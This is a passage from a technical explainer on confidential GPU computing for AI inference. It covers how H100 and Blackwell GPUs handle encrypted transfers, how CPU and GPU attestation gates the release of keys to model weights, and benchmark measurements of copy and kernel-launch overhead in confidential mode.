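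Some functions cannot work this way because they give a device direct access to memory. For example, a program can normally register part of its own memory for the GPU to read directly, but in confidential mode the call to do so returns an error. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, confidential mode also does not support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card exchange data with GPU memory without going through the CPU's memory.

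Blackwell hardware can in principle access private memory directly, without a staging buffer. But Gu and colleagues note that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell.

### One kernel launch

The CPU also has to send the GPU instructions for processing the data. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU, for example to multiply two matrices, and a kernel launch is the CPU's instruction to run it.

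To launch a GPU kernel on an ordinary server, the driver writes the kernel's arguments, such as the addresses of its inputs, into memory that both the CPU and the GPU can reach. It adds a launch configuration that specifies where the kernel's code is and how many threads should run it. It then puts a pointer to the commands in a queue and signals the GPU to read it. All of this needs protection from the host, which could otherwise change the commands and make the GPU run the wrong code or use the wrong data.

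The CUDA driver is closed source, so Gu and colleagues could not follow a launch from start to finish. They saw the driver collect keys for both SEC2 and the copy engines. From this and from what needs protecting, they infer that a launch works roughly as follows:

1. Before the launch, a copy engine loads the kernel's code into protected memory by the same route as other data.
2. The driver encrypts the arguments and the launch configuration and puts them in the staging buffer.
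3. A security engine, probably SEC2, fetches them, checks them and decrypts them into protected memory.
4. The GPU starts the kernel from there.

Researchers could trace one kind of submission in full because NVIDIA publishes the source code of the driver for unified virtual memory, a feature that moves pages between CPU and GPU memory automatically. At start-up, SEC2 checks a set of signed commands that create 16 launch channels, whose queues sit in protected memory. To submit a task, the driver encrypts the task's commands and a short launcher, then puts both in the staging buffer. A fixed routine in protected memory decrypts the launcher. The launcher decrypts the commands and queues them on another copy engine, which carries them out. A companion channel then prepares the launch channel for its next task, and the GPU reports progress through encrypted signals.

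One small task therefore requires two rounds of encryption and decryption and several queue operations. CUDA launches may use the same channels, but Gu and colleagues could not confirm this. Every submission requires this extra work, however little computing it involves. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the resulting delay often slows inference more than the slower data transfers do.

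Gu and colleagues found that some bookkeeping data, such as positions in SEC2's queue, remained unencrypted in shared memory. The host can read this data and in some cases change it, although SEC2 still checks the signatures on the commands.

### Does the GPU encrypt its own memory?

The H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as both Yang and colleagues and *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) report. The weights, the KV cache and all intermediate results are stored there unencrypted, and the H100's firewall keeps the host's software out. A host that got past the firewall could read the weights directly, whereas one that got past the access checks on CPU memory would still find encrypted data.

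The case for leaving HBM unencrypted is that its construction makes it hard to tap. Unlike a server's removable memory modules, HBM consists of stacked chips connected vertically through the silicon. The stacks sit next to the GPU's processor in the same package, on a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. An attacker would have to open the package and tap extremely fine wires while the GPU kept working, which Gu and colleagues judge would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA places such attacks outside its threat model, though it does promise protection against probes on PCIe and on the CPU's memory modules.

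This argument is plausible, but Yang and colleagues present it as an assumption that earlier research shares, not as something they tested. Leaving memory unencrypted clearly helps speed. Chrapek and colleagues identified memory encryption as a major source of overhead in their tests of CPU inference, and the H100 avoids it.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their HBM. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, an early Blackwell model, introduces HBM encryption, but they could not rent one in confidential mode to test it. NVIDIA's documents do not support this. The 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur lists encrypted links between GPUs as new in Blackwell but does not mention encrypted HBM. It does refer to keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but the 2023 paper on the H100 contains nearly the same sentence, even though the H100's memory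 is unencrypted.

The best clue to which GPUs encrypt their memory traffic is in NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes. They state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the processor's package, encrypts traffic to that memory. The entry for the B200, which uses HBM, is almost identical but lacks that statement. The difference fits the physical argument, since a probe can reach separate memory chips much more easily than a stack inside the package.

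The B200 therefore most likely leaves its memory unencrypted, as the H100 does, although NVIDIA does not state this explicitly in its documents. Unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise, anyone renting one should assume that only the firewall and the sealed package protect the weights once they are in GPU memory.

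## How does a model owner check the machine before releasing the weights?

The host controls both the virtual machine's launch and the GPU's confidential mode, so the model owner has to confirm through attestation that the virtual machine and the GPU are both protected. The owner releases the key to the weights only if the signed reports from the CPU and the GPU match what it has approved.

### Whose secrets a design protects

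Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) treats hiding the weights and hiding users' data as separate goals, and a system can meet either or both. (Pattern Labs is a security company that now goes by the name Irregular.)

| What the design hides | Who checks the reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users' data from the developer and the operator | User | Cohere's encrypted Model Vault |
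| Weights from the operator | Developer | A private model on a rented server, where the provider decrypts users' requests before passing them on |
| Both | Developer and user | NVIDIA's reference design for private models on customers' own servers |

NVIDIA contrasts its design with the usual choices, a cloud API or downloadable weights. The API protects the developer's weights but exposes the customer's data to the developer. With downloadable weights, the customer can keep its data on its own systems, but the developer has to hand over the model.

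Suppose a developer wants both kinds of protection and plans to run a private model on a customer's server with Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100.

### Encrypted weights on the operator's disk

The developer encrypts the weights with a random data key *D*. It then encrypts *D* with a master key *K*, which stays in a key service that the developer trusts. The operator's disk holds

*Enc*(*D*, weights) and *Enc*(*K*, *D*).

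In this arrangement, called envelope encryption, the key service handles only a few bytes, however large the model is. The operator can copy both files but can't read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the copies still have some value, because a thief can store them until a key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

The developer also builds the virtual machine's image, which contains the operating system, the GPU driver and the inference server. The image usually isn't encrypted, so it must not contain secrets. The developer computes the measurements that a correct launch should produce and gives these reference values to the verifier, the program that will check the reports.

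The operator then starts the image, and the TDX module measures it as it loads. If the operator has altered the image, the measurements will differ and the key service will not release the key.

### The CPU's report

The verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number used only once. The attestation report has to include this number, so the operator can't answer with an old report.

The security company CENSUS worked through the whole procedure on early-access Google Cloud machines with TDX and H100 GPUs. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) lists the parts of a TDX report that matter most:

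| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | Measurement of the TDX module |
| MRTD | Measurement of the virtual machine's initial memory, usually its boot firmware |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Measurements of software loaded during and after boot |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses, such as the nonce |

On TDX, Intel's quoting enclave signs the report. The verifier follows the certificates from that signature up to Intel's root certificate, checks that Intel has revoked none of them, and looks up whether the platform's firmware is up to date. It then compares the measurements with the reference values and confirms that debugging is off. For SEV-SNP, it follows AMD's certificates instead.

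The developer can run these checks itself with data that Intel publishes, or send the report to Intel Trust Authority, an online service that returns a signed verdict. CENSUS tried both. The service saves work, but the developer has to trust one more party and still has to check the verdict's signature, its nonce and which policies it matched.

Getting reliable reference values took more effort. CENSUS could predict one of the boot registers exactly from a standard Ubuntu image. It could also reproduce the firmware measurement with a Google tool, although part of the firmware's source was closed. CENSUS did not precompute RTMR0, which varies more between launches.

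### The GPU's report

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. At every start, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key, which signs its reports. Gu and colleagues traced the five certificates that connect this key to NVIDIA:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Holds the public key for checking reports; the GPU's fused key signs it |
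| Device identity | GPU | Identifies this particular GPU; NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs it |
| Provisioner | Driver | Links the device to NVIDIA's higher certificates |
| Model | Driver | Continues the link towards the root |
| Root | Driver, then replaced by the verifier's own copy | Anchors the chain |

The replacement in the last row matters because a malicious driver could otherwise supply a chain ending in its own root. The verifier also asks NVIDIA's online service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the service's responses also carry a nonce, which prevents the host from replaying a "good" status from before a revocation.

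The GPU then returns a signed report with 64 measurement records. Each record contains a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The report also lists the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads files of reference values for those versions from NVIDIA, checks the files' signatures, and compares each record with the allowed values. The GPU fails if any record doesn't match. Outdated firmware can still match, because the verifier uses the reference values for whatever version the report lists, so the developer's policy has to set a minimum version.

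A failed check does not always mean tampering. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which the record at index 9 doesn't match, and the workaround is to fully stop the machine.

Many customers leave the comparison to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which receives the GPU's report and returns a signed result. NVIDIA says the service checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements, but CENSUS used it only for the GPU and checked the CPU separately.

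If everything matches, software in the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready. CENSUS had to repeat this step after every reboot. The GPU's report doesn't include the ready state, so a remote verifier can't tell from the report whether the GPU is ready.

The GPU's report also doesn't verify the driver. It covers the firmware the driver loads into the GPU, but a malicious driver could load genuine firmware and then leak the session keys. Only the CPU's report can rule this out, because the driver is part of the virtual machine's image. CENSUS recommends that the image also verify its own files as it runs. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, accordingly uses the CPU as the anchor of trust and adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report.

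### Tying the two reports together

Two valid reports can still mislead the verifier if they come from different machines. Suppose the operator starts the approved virtual machine but gives it a GPU with confidential mode switched off. When the verifier sends a nonce for the GPU, the operator forwards it to a properly configured H100 in another rack, which signs a genuine report with the correct nonce. A verifier that collects the two reports separately would find both valid and release the key, and the weights could end up in GPU memory that the host can read.

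The remedy is to have the measured software inside the virtual machine collect the GPU's report through its own driver. The CPU's report shows that this software is the approved version, so the verifier can trust it to ask the right GPU. CENSUS built the link by hand:

1. The client sends a nonce to a small server program in the virtual machine.
2. The program creates a new key pair and a certificate. It puts the nonce and a hash of the certificate in REPORTDATA, and returns the certificate with the signed CPU report.
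3. The client checks the report and confirms that the hash matches the certificate.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection to the program and checks that it uses the same certificate. The host can't impersonate the program because the private key never leaves protected memory.
5. Over this connection, the program confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode and not in developer mode, requests its report with a fresh nonce, and returns the result.

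CENSUS had to do this because Intel's combined check of CPU and GPU did not work on Google Cloud in April 2025. Intel now lists support for H100 and B200 GPUs, alone or in groups. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a standard format for one verdict that covers a TDX virtual machine and its GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It is a draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards.

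*Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes related attacks that combine valid evidence from several machines. Its defence links the virtual machine's report to evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module, a security chip, so that the verifier can tell whether all the evidence came from the same physical server. The cloud provider vouches for the chip's evidence, so the method is better suited to a customer who trusts the provider to identify its own servers than to one who does not trust the provider at all.

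### Releasing the key

With the reports checked, the key service can release the data key. The virtual machine generates a temporary key pair, includes the public half *P* in its attestation evidence, and sends the evidence to the key service along with *Enc*(*K*, *D*). The service recovers *D* and returns

*Enc*(*P*, *D*).

The host carries this message but can't decrypt it, because the private half of *P* exists only in the virtual machine's protected memory. The virtual machine recovers *D*, reads the encrypted weights from disk and decrypts them. The driver then encrypts them again with its session keys and sends them to the GPU.

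The location of the key service determines who could bypass all of this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's key service | May already support attestation policies | The provider, or an intruder in the developer's cloud account, could change the policy and decrypt the weights |
| Developer's own server | The provider can't change the policy | The developer must build the checks correctly and secure a connection over an outside network |
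| Inside the confidential virtual machine | The key never leaves protected memory | The key is hard to preserve across restarts |

They read RAND's two highest security levels, which cover theft by states, as effectively requiring the key service to run inside the protected environment. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

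The developer also has to withdraw approval from flawed images by having the key service reject their measurements. Otherwise, if an approved image has a flaw that lets an outsider run code in it, the operator can keep a copy, start it even after the developer has published a fix, pass attestation, and use the flaw to take the weights.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists what the verifier should reject, including stale evidence, unexpected firmware, revoked certificates and an unapproved GPU state. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* turns several of these into tests to run before production. In these tests, a server with an altered image or a GPU out of confidential mode must fail to get the key.

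The same list includes an attempt to open a command line inside the protected environment. Many companies run inference under Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnclaveX* that a Kubernetes administrator can normally run `kubectl exec` and get full control inside a confidential virtual machine. The hardware keeps the hypervisor out, but it doesn't stop an administrator from using this standard Kubernetes command.

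EnclaveX therefore releases keys to one attested application instead of the whole virtual machine. The owner writes a policy listing which keys each application may have. After the usual CPU and GPU checks, a module in the guest's kernel hashes the running application and signs the result. A key service in its own trusted execution environment compares the hash with the policy before sending the keys. The guest's kernel also has its memory-dump features disabled so that an administrator can't copy the keys from the application's memory. This protection depends on the kernel, not the processor. In the mode that Schambach and colleagues tested, the application's memory had no encryption beyond the virtual machine's.

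The researchers timed 100 runs on a server with TDX and an NVIDIA H200. Attesting the virtual machine and the GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and the application check added 0.015 seconds, or about 1%. The 0.015-second figure is rough because its standard deviation was ten times as large. A production system would probably take longer, because the verifier ran on the same server and Intel's certificates were already cached. The researchers also had to skip Intel's signature check because the hardware was pre-production, and their verifier didn't recognise some of the H200's measurements. Even a start-up delay of several seconds would matter little.

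### A user's session

The key release protects the weights but not the prompts. An ordinary gateway could still expose the prompts, as happened in the largest breach Dragos found. To hide them from the provider, the user's prompts must stay encrypted until they are inside the confidential virtual machine.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, offers this in the encrypted version of Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated deployment. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the encrypted version went live on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge. Each model runs on one H100 in confidential mode, and Cohere's *Supported models* lists the United States as the only region so far.

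Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a session in which the virtual machine first generates a key pair and includes the public key in its attestation evidence. A proxy program on the customer's side fetches this key and confirms that it belongs to an approved machine. The proxy then encrypts each prompt with the key, and Cohere's load balancer forwards the prompt but cannot decrypt it. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model, encrypts the reply and sends it back.

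The check depends on the CPU. On SEV-SNP, the proxy sends a new nonce and examines the CPU's evidence itself, but relies on NVIDIA's service for the GPU. On TDX, Intel Trust Authority does the checking and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. The token also gives auditors a record they can verify later. The SEV-SNP route involves fewer outside parties, but Cohere notes that it leaves no such record, because a temporary key inside the customer's own proxy signs the result.

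Kerner found it unclear whether Cohere verifies the machine once at boot or on every request. According to Cohere's documentation, the proxy checks the machine before each session, and every reply comes with an attestation certificate that the customer's software can inspect. NVIDIA calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event". One check is enough for a developer who releases a key once, but a user who connects weeks later needs to know what is running at that point.

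### What a valid report leaves open

If nobody has stolen a signing key, a valid report shows that genuine hardware, in a protected configuration, loaded software with particular hashes. It doesn't show that the software is harmless. An inference server that sent every prompt to its developer would pass if its hash was on the approved list, and so would one with an undiscovered flaw like the SGLang bug at NEAR AI.

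The hashes may not identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose image that can load many models, which saves rebuilding and rechecking it for each one. Unless the image also checks a fingerprint of the weights, a user can't tell from the hashes which model is running.

A developer who wants only to hide its weights can write the serving code itself and knows what is in it, but users have to trust code from the company they want to keep out. Publishing the source helps users only if they can connect it to the hash in the report. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file and can compare its hash with the attested one. Compiling the program, packing it into a container and building the final image must all be reproducible. If they aren't, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the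 finished program with its source, which is slower and less certain.

A developer could also approve a special version for one targeted user. If the user's software accepts only versions in an append-only public log, the developer has to publish the special version where others can find it, but someone still has to check the log.

Existing services vary in how much they let outsiders check. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for TDX and H100 machines, finds that Apple publishes the server images for its Private Cloud Compute in such a log but only part of the source and build process, so outsiders can inspect the images but not rebuild them. It finds no published programs or source from Google or Anthropic, although for Anthropic it assesses a design paper. It also objects that Apple makes the chips that vouch for Apple's own service. The text makes the same objection to Google,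 but the comparison table contradicts this by giving Google the top rating for separating the roles of chip maker and service operator.

Cohere told Kerner in September that it planned to open the full serving stack behind Model Vault so that auditors could confirm that the stack doesn't log or leak data. Its documentation now describes the virtual machine image, the container policy and the inference workload as open source and reproducibly built. Cohere also publishes the approved measurements as signed releases. For SEV-SNP, the customer's proxy installs a release only after checking a signature that ties it to a public log. The log records which measurements Cohere approved, but to confirm that they came from the published source, customers need to rebuild the software themselves or rely on someone independent who has.

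Even a successful rebuild would leave some code unexamined. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that some firmware and virtual devices from the hardware vendors and the cloud platform are closed source, so attestation can confirm their version but outsiders cannot audit them. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got a matching hash, but in April 2025 Intel offered no way to do the same for the TDX module, which controls every confidential virtual machine on the server.

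## How much slower is the path between CPU and GPU, and why?

Confidential mode slows the path between CPU and GPU. Each byte takes longer to copy because the CPU has to encrypt it and pass it through the staging buffer, and each kernel launch takes longer because the driver has to protect the command. Chrapek and colleagues identify these as the main sources of overhead on a confidential H100, and NVIDIA identifies the same two for Blackwell. Which one matters depends on the program. Loading a model copies many gigabytes, while producing one token can take hundreds of launches but copies only a few kilobytes.

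### Who measured it, and how

Yang and colleagues at the University of Virginia used a server with two Intel Xeon 6530 processors and H100 NVL GPUs. They ran the same programs in a TDX virtual machine with the GPU in confidential mode and in an ordinary virtual machine with that mode off. To keep timings stable, they fixed the processor clock at 2.1 GHz and gave the virtual machine 16 cores in the part of the server nearest the GPU. They measured the raw overhead with standard GPU benchmarks, such as matrix multiplication, clustering and graph search.

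Asad and Grunseid also used TDX, on their server with eight B200 GPUs. In each comparison, they kept the disks, model files and GPUs the same and changed only the TDX protection and the GPU's confidential mode. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing that confidential inference adds little overhead.

Two more companies that run confidential inference, Tinfoil and Phala, published measurements in 2026, both using TDX. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports Tinfoil's tests on the B300 and the older H200. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports Phala's tests on the B300, the RTX Pro 6000 and the H200. All the Blackwell figures come from companies that run confidential inference, and the only academic study used older hardware and software.

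Confidential mode also makes these slowdowns harder to measure, because it restricts the GPU's performance counters and fine-grained timers. Asad and Grunseid found that CUDA's usual timing function could return negative durations, so they used a clock register in the GPU or total running time instead. Yang and colleagues used developer mode to read the counters, so their timings may differ somewhat from those in production.

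### Where a program's time goes

Yang and colleagues divide a program's total running time *P* into four parts, for copying, launching, running kernels and everything else:

*P* = (1 − *α*)*T*<sub>mem</sub> + Σ(*KLO* + *LQT*) + Σ(1 − *β<sub>i</sub>*)(*KET* + *KQT*) + *T*<sub>other</sub>.

| Symbol | Meaning | Average change in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| *T*<sub>mem</sub> | Time spent copying data | 5.80 times as long |
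| *KLO* | Time the CPU takes to issue one launch | 1.42 times as long |
| *LQT* | Wait before the CPU can start the next launch | 1.43 times as long |
| *KET* | Time the GPU takes to run the kernel | 0.48% longer |
| *KQT* | Wait between a launch and the kernel's start | 2.32 times as long |
| *T*<sub>other</sub> | Allocating and freeing memory, and waiting for the GPU to finish | Allocating GPU memory: 5.67 times; freeing it: 10.54 times |

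The figures for kernels leave out programs that use unified memory, which behave very differently.

The factors *α* and *β<sub>i</sub>* account for overlap. *α* is the share of copying time during which the program does other work. *β<sub>i</sub>* is the share of kernel *i*'s time that passes while the CPU is still issuing launches.

The CPU can prepare later launches while the GPU is busy, which can completely hide the delay from a slow launch. If each kernel runs for a long time, the total running time hardly changes, but if the kernels are short, the GPU finishes each one and waits for the CPU. Yang and colleagues saw this in one benchmark with 1,611 launches and another with 254, where launching took up most of the running time.

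### The cost of copying each byte

Yang and colleagues timed copies of 64 bytes to 1 GB, and the fastest in confidential mode reached 3.03 GB/s. In their tests, one CPU core ran AES-GCM, the encryption the driver uses, at 3.36 GB/s. The two speeds are close because the driver encrypts data in software before the GPU can fetch it. Across the benchmark programs, copying slowed by a factor of 1.17 to 19.69.

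Newer servers copy about three times as fast:

| Study | GPU | Confidential mode off (GB/s) | Confidential mode on (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | H100 | Not listed | 3.03 |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 51.6 | About 10 in one test, 3.5 in another |
| Yin and Wang | H200 | 55.3 | 10.0 |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 55.5 | 11.3 |
| Verma and Drean, pinned memory | B300 | 55.7 | 4 to 11 |
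| Verma and Drean, pageable memory | B300 | 19.2 | 15.0 |

All of these are for copies from CPU to GPU. On the B300, Yin and Wang's figures amount to a throughput loss of 80%.

Faster encryption probably explains the improvement. On their newer Xeon, Asad and Grunseid measured 13.9 GB/s of AES-GCM on one core, about four times the earlier figure. Clock speed alone can't explain that increase, because the older processor would have to run at nearly 9 GHz to match it. Their software also used newer instructions that encrypt several blocks at once, whereas Yang and colleagues mention only the basic AES instructions. The GPU's generation does not explain the improvement, since the H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100 and still reached 10 GB/s.

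A rough calculation, assuming the steps run one after another, supports this explanation. Copying 1 GB at 3.03 GB/s takes 330 milliseconds, of which encryption at 3.36 GB/s takes 298. Copying it at 10 GB/s takes 100 milliseconds, of which encryption takes 72. Everything besides encryption takes about 30 milliseconds in both cases.

Asad and Grunseid report conflicting transfer speeds with protection on. Large transfers reached 9.6 GB/s when they varied the copy size, and a separate test with one thread reached 10.2 GB/s. But they also report 3.5 GB/s, against 51.6 GB/s without protection, and do not explain why this result is so much lower than the other two. It appears among measurements on four GPUs, so the set-up may have differed. The speeds near 10 GB/s are better supported, because Yin and Wang got similar results on two other GPUs, but the wide range in Verma and Drean's results suggests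 that some programs get much less.

#### Pinned memory loses its advantage

Part of that range may come from how the program allocates CPU memory. Transfers are normally fastest from pinned memory, which the GPU can read directly because the operating system does not move it. Data in ordinary, pageable memory needs an extra copy first. In confidential mode, pinned data needs an extra copy too, because it goes through the staging buffer.

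Yang and colleagues found almost no difference between pinned and unpinned memory in confidential mode. Verma and Drean found that pinned memory was slower, at 4 to 11 GB/s compared with 15.0 GB/s for unpinned memory. Their best guess is that NVIDIA has not optimised the pinned path, but they write that only NVIDIA can say for certain. Pinning memory, which programmers are usually advised to do, therefore either makes almost no difference in confidential mode or slows copying.

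#### Small copies pay mostly a fixed cost

Asad and Grunseid's transfer rates fall sharply for small copies. The third column here follows from the first two:

| Size of copy | Rate (GB/s) | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 | About 32 µs |
| 64 KB | 1.86 | About 35 µs |
| 256 KB | 4.93 | About 53 µs |
| 1 MB | 7.21 | About 145 µs |
| 64 MB | 9.64 | About 7,000 µs |

A 64 KB copy takes hardly longer than a 4 KB one. A 10,000-token prompt is 40 KB, so it would take about 35 microseconds to reach the GPU, nearly all of it fixed overhead.

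Asad and Grunseid attribute the fixed cost to preparing the cipher, which takes 3 to 6 microseconds whatever the size of the copy. But by their own rates the whole copy takes more than 30 microseconds, so preparing the cipher is only a small part of the fixed cost. Some of the remaining time would be needed even without protection. Yin and Wang timed 32-byte copies from GPU to CPU at 17 microseconds with confidential mode off and 40 with it on, so the protection added about 23.

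Yin and Wang also write that every copy to the GPU takes roughly 330 microseconds to set up. Given the times in the table, that can't be true of small copies in general. Their figure comes from profiling an inference server that allocated new memory for each copy, so it may include the time spent preparing that memory.

#### More threads do not help, but more contexts do

Copying from several threads at once did not speed up transfers to the GPU in Asad and Grunseid's tests. The rate stayed at 10.2 GB/s with four threads, then fell to 7.8 with eight and 5.4 with sixteen. They explain that the driver runs its secure session with each GPU, including the encryption, on a single core, and conclude that only adding GPUs can raise the total rate.

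Yin and Wang's results narrow that conclusion. A program uses a GPU through a CUDA context, which holds its memory and its queues of work. A context can hold several of these queues, called streams, which normally run side by side. On the RTX Pro 6000, adding streams did not help, but going from one context to 24 raised the rate from about 5 to 35 GB/s. On the B300, several processes reached 34 GB/s, or 62% of the unprotected rate. Asad and Grunseid had tested threads within one context. Contexts are slow to create, so this remedy is better suited to large transfers, such as loading a model, than to brief copies during inference.

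Yin and Wang also tested whether encryption speed limits the transfer rate. When they disabled the processor's AES instructions, the combined rate in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. When they disabled only the newer, wider instructions, it fell by 3.4%. They conclude that the GPU's small number of secure copy channels and the setup for each transfer limit the rate, not the cipher. But one context could not reach 40.4 GB/s in their tests, so the result applies to many contexts sharing the work. In a single context, encryption on one core probably still takes most of the time.

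Confidential mode also removes a common way to hide copying time. A program can normally request an asynchronous copy and do other work while the data moves. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode the same request blocked the CPU thread until the copy finished, even with pinned memory. Verma and Drean saw the same blocking when copying results back from the GPU. The wait is short for a few bytes, but an inference server may have to wait for every token.

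### The cost of each kernel launch

Asad and Grunseid wrote a small CUDA program to measure how long each additional launch takes in a long series, without the delays that an inference server would add. A launch took 3.45 microseconds with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on, or about 4.6 times as long. They label this "3.5×", which counts only the added time. Waiting for the GPU to finish took almost the same time in both modes, 1.62 microseconds with confidential mode off and 1.67 with it on.

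Other tests also found slower launches, but by different amounts:

| Study | GPU | Off (µs) | On (µs) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, average over programs | H100 | Not listed | Not listed | 1.42 |
| Verma and Drean | H200 | Not listed | Not listed | About 2.0 |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | 7.4 | 26 | 3.5 |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 3.45 | 15.7 | 4.6 |

The overhead per launch seems higher on Blackwell than on Hopper, as Verma and Drean found when they tested both. Yang and colleagues' figure is low partly because they averaged over whole programs, including the first launch of each kernel, which is slow even without protection and so makes the relative increase smaller. Individual programs varied widely, up to 5.31 times for one with only ten launches.

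On Blackwell, the delay also depends on how many GPUs are assigned to the virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch with all eight GPUs assigned, roughly double the single-GPU figure. Verma and Drean saw a similar doubling between one GPU and two on Blackwell, but not on Hopper. Neither team can explain the increase.

#### Why a launch takes longer

Researchers agree that launches are slower but give different reasons. Yang and colleagues recorded which functions ran during a launch inside a TDX virtual machine. With confidential mode on, the chain of calls grew from about 37 levels to 52. The extra calls included allocating a staging buffer and converting private pages to shared ones, which requires help from the hypervisor. They conclude that these hypervisor calls cause most of the delay.

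That explains a program's first launches better than its later ones, because a driver can reuse a staging buffer once it has one. Asad and Grunseid instead blame the encrypted command channel to the GPU System Processor, whereas Gu and colleagues had inferred that launches probably go through SEC2. Verma and Drean found that setup before encryption took most of the extra time.

Encrypting the command is unlikely to be the main cause of the delay, since a launch contains little data. Asad and Grunseid also report that encryption used only about 2% of the processor's time in an inference test that launched every kernel separately. The remaining candidates are hypervisor calls, the driver's own preparation and the GPU's firmware. NVIDIA has not published a breakdown that would show which of them matters most.

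### Estimating the added time

Asad and Grunseid estimate the added time for one step of decoding by multiplying the number of launches by 12 microseconds, the difference between their two launch times. Their transfer measurements supply a second term for data copied during the step:

Δ*t* ≈ *n* × 12 µs + *B* / *w*.

Here *n* is the number of launches, *B* is the number of bytes copied, and *w* is the encrypted bandwidth, about 10 GB/s for large copies. The formula slightly overestimates the added time for large copies, because it doesn't subtract the time an unprotected copy would take. It underestimates the added time for small copies, because it ignores their fixed overhead.

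At these rates, one launch costs as much as copying 120 KB. Consider two examples:

- A decode step with 200 launches that copies 20 KB takes an extra 2.4 milliseconds for the launches and 0.002 for the bytes. Even with a fixed cost of 23 microseconds for each of several small copies, launches account for nearly all of the delay.
- A program that copies 1 GB and makes 100 launches takes an extra 1.2 milliseconds for the launches and up to 100 for the bytes.

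#### Testing the estimate

Asad and Grunseid wrote a synthetic program that imitates one decode step. It runs 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each, plus a final one to produce the output, which takes about 181 kernel launches, and then copies the result back to the CPU. They ran it first in eager mode, in which the CPU launches every kernel separately, and then as a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of launches that the CPU can start with a single command.

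| How the program launches its kernels | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Added time | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs | 58% |
| CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs | 3.4% |

The graph removed nearly all of the added time, which is good evidence that launches cause it. But the formula predicts an increase of only 181 × 12 = 2,172 microseconds for the eager step, and the actual increase was 3,714 microseconds, so about 40% of it is unexplained. Asad and Grunseid treat the experiment as confirming their model and do not discuss the gap.

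Overlap should make the increase smaller, so it cannot explain the gap. The graph run shows that the GPU takes about 2,500 microseconds for the step. In confidential mode, 181 launches at 15.7 microseconds each take about 2,840. The step would take little more than 2,840 microseconds if the CPU issued the launches while the GPU was working, and about 5,340 if nothing overlapped. The measured time was 6,358, so either each launch took longer than in the simple test or the program sent more commands than the 181 counted. NVIDIA's matrix library can use more than one kernel for a multiplication, which might account for some of the extra commands.

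A smaller test fits much better. It ran eight kernels per step plus one to choose the token, and took 172.6 microseconds in eager mode and 45.2 as a graph, apparently with confidential mode on. The graph replaces nine launches with one, which should save 8 × 15.7 = 126 microseconds, and the measured saving was 127.

The estimate is useful for judging whether launches matter, but not for predicting the exact slowdown. It was too low by a factor of 1.7 in the larger test, and it would be too high for a program whose long kernels hide the launches. Someone planning a server can start by counting its launches but will still need to measure the slowdown, especially with several GPUs, where the overhead per launch may double.

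### Computation on the GPU, and unified memory

Once the data and commands have arrived, the GPU runs at almost full speed. Yang and colleagues' 0.48% increase is an average over ordinary benchmark kernels. On a B300, Yin and Wang ran 96,000 matrix multiplications in one CUDA graph, and confidential mode added 0.12%. These results fit the finding that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory, and suggest that if the B300 does, the encryption barely slows it. However, one of Yin and Wang's memory tests ran 9% slower, at 2,879 GB/s compared with 3,156 GB/s, and they do not explain why.

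With unified memory, the driver moves pages between CPU and GPU automatically. When a kernel needs a page that is still in CPU memory, the GPU stops to fetch it. This page fault usually takes 20 to 50 microseconds even without confidential mode. In confidential mode, the driver also has to encrypt the page and pass it through the staging buffer. A kernel that touches many pages can cause thousands of these faults.

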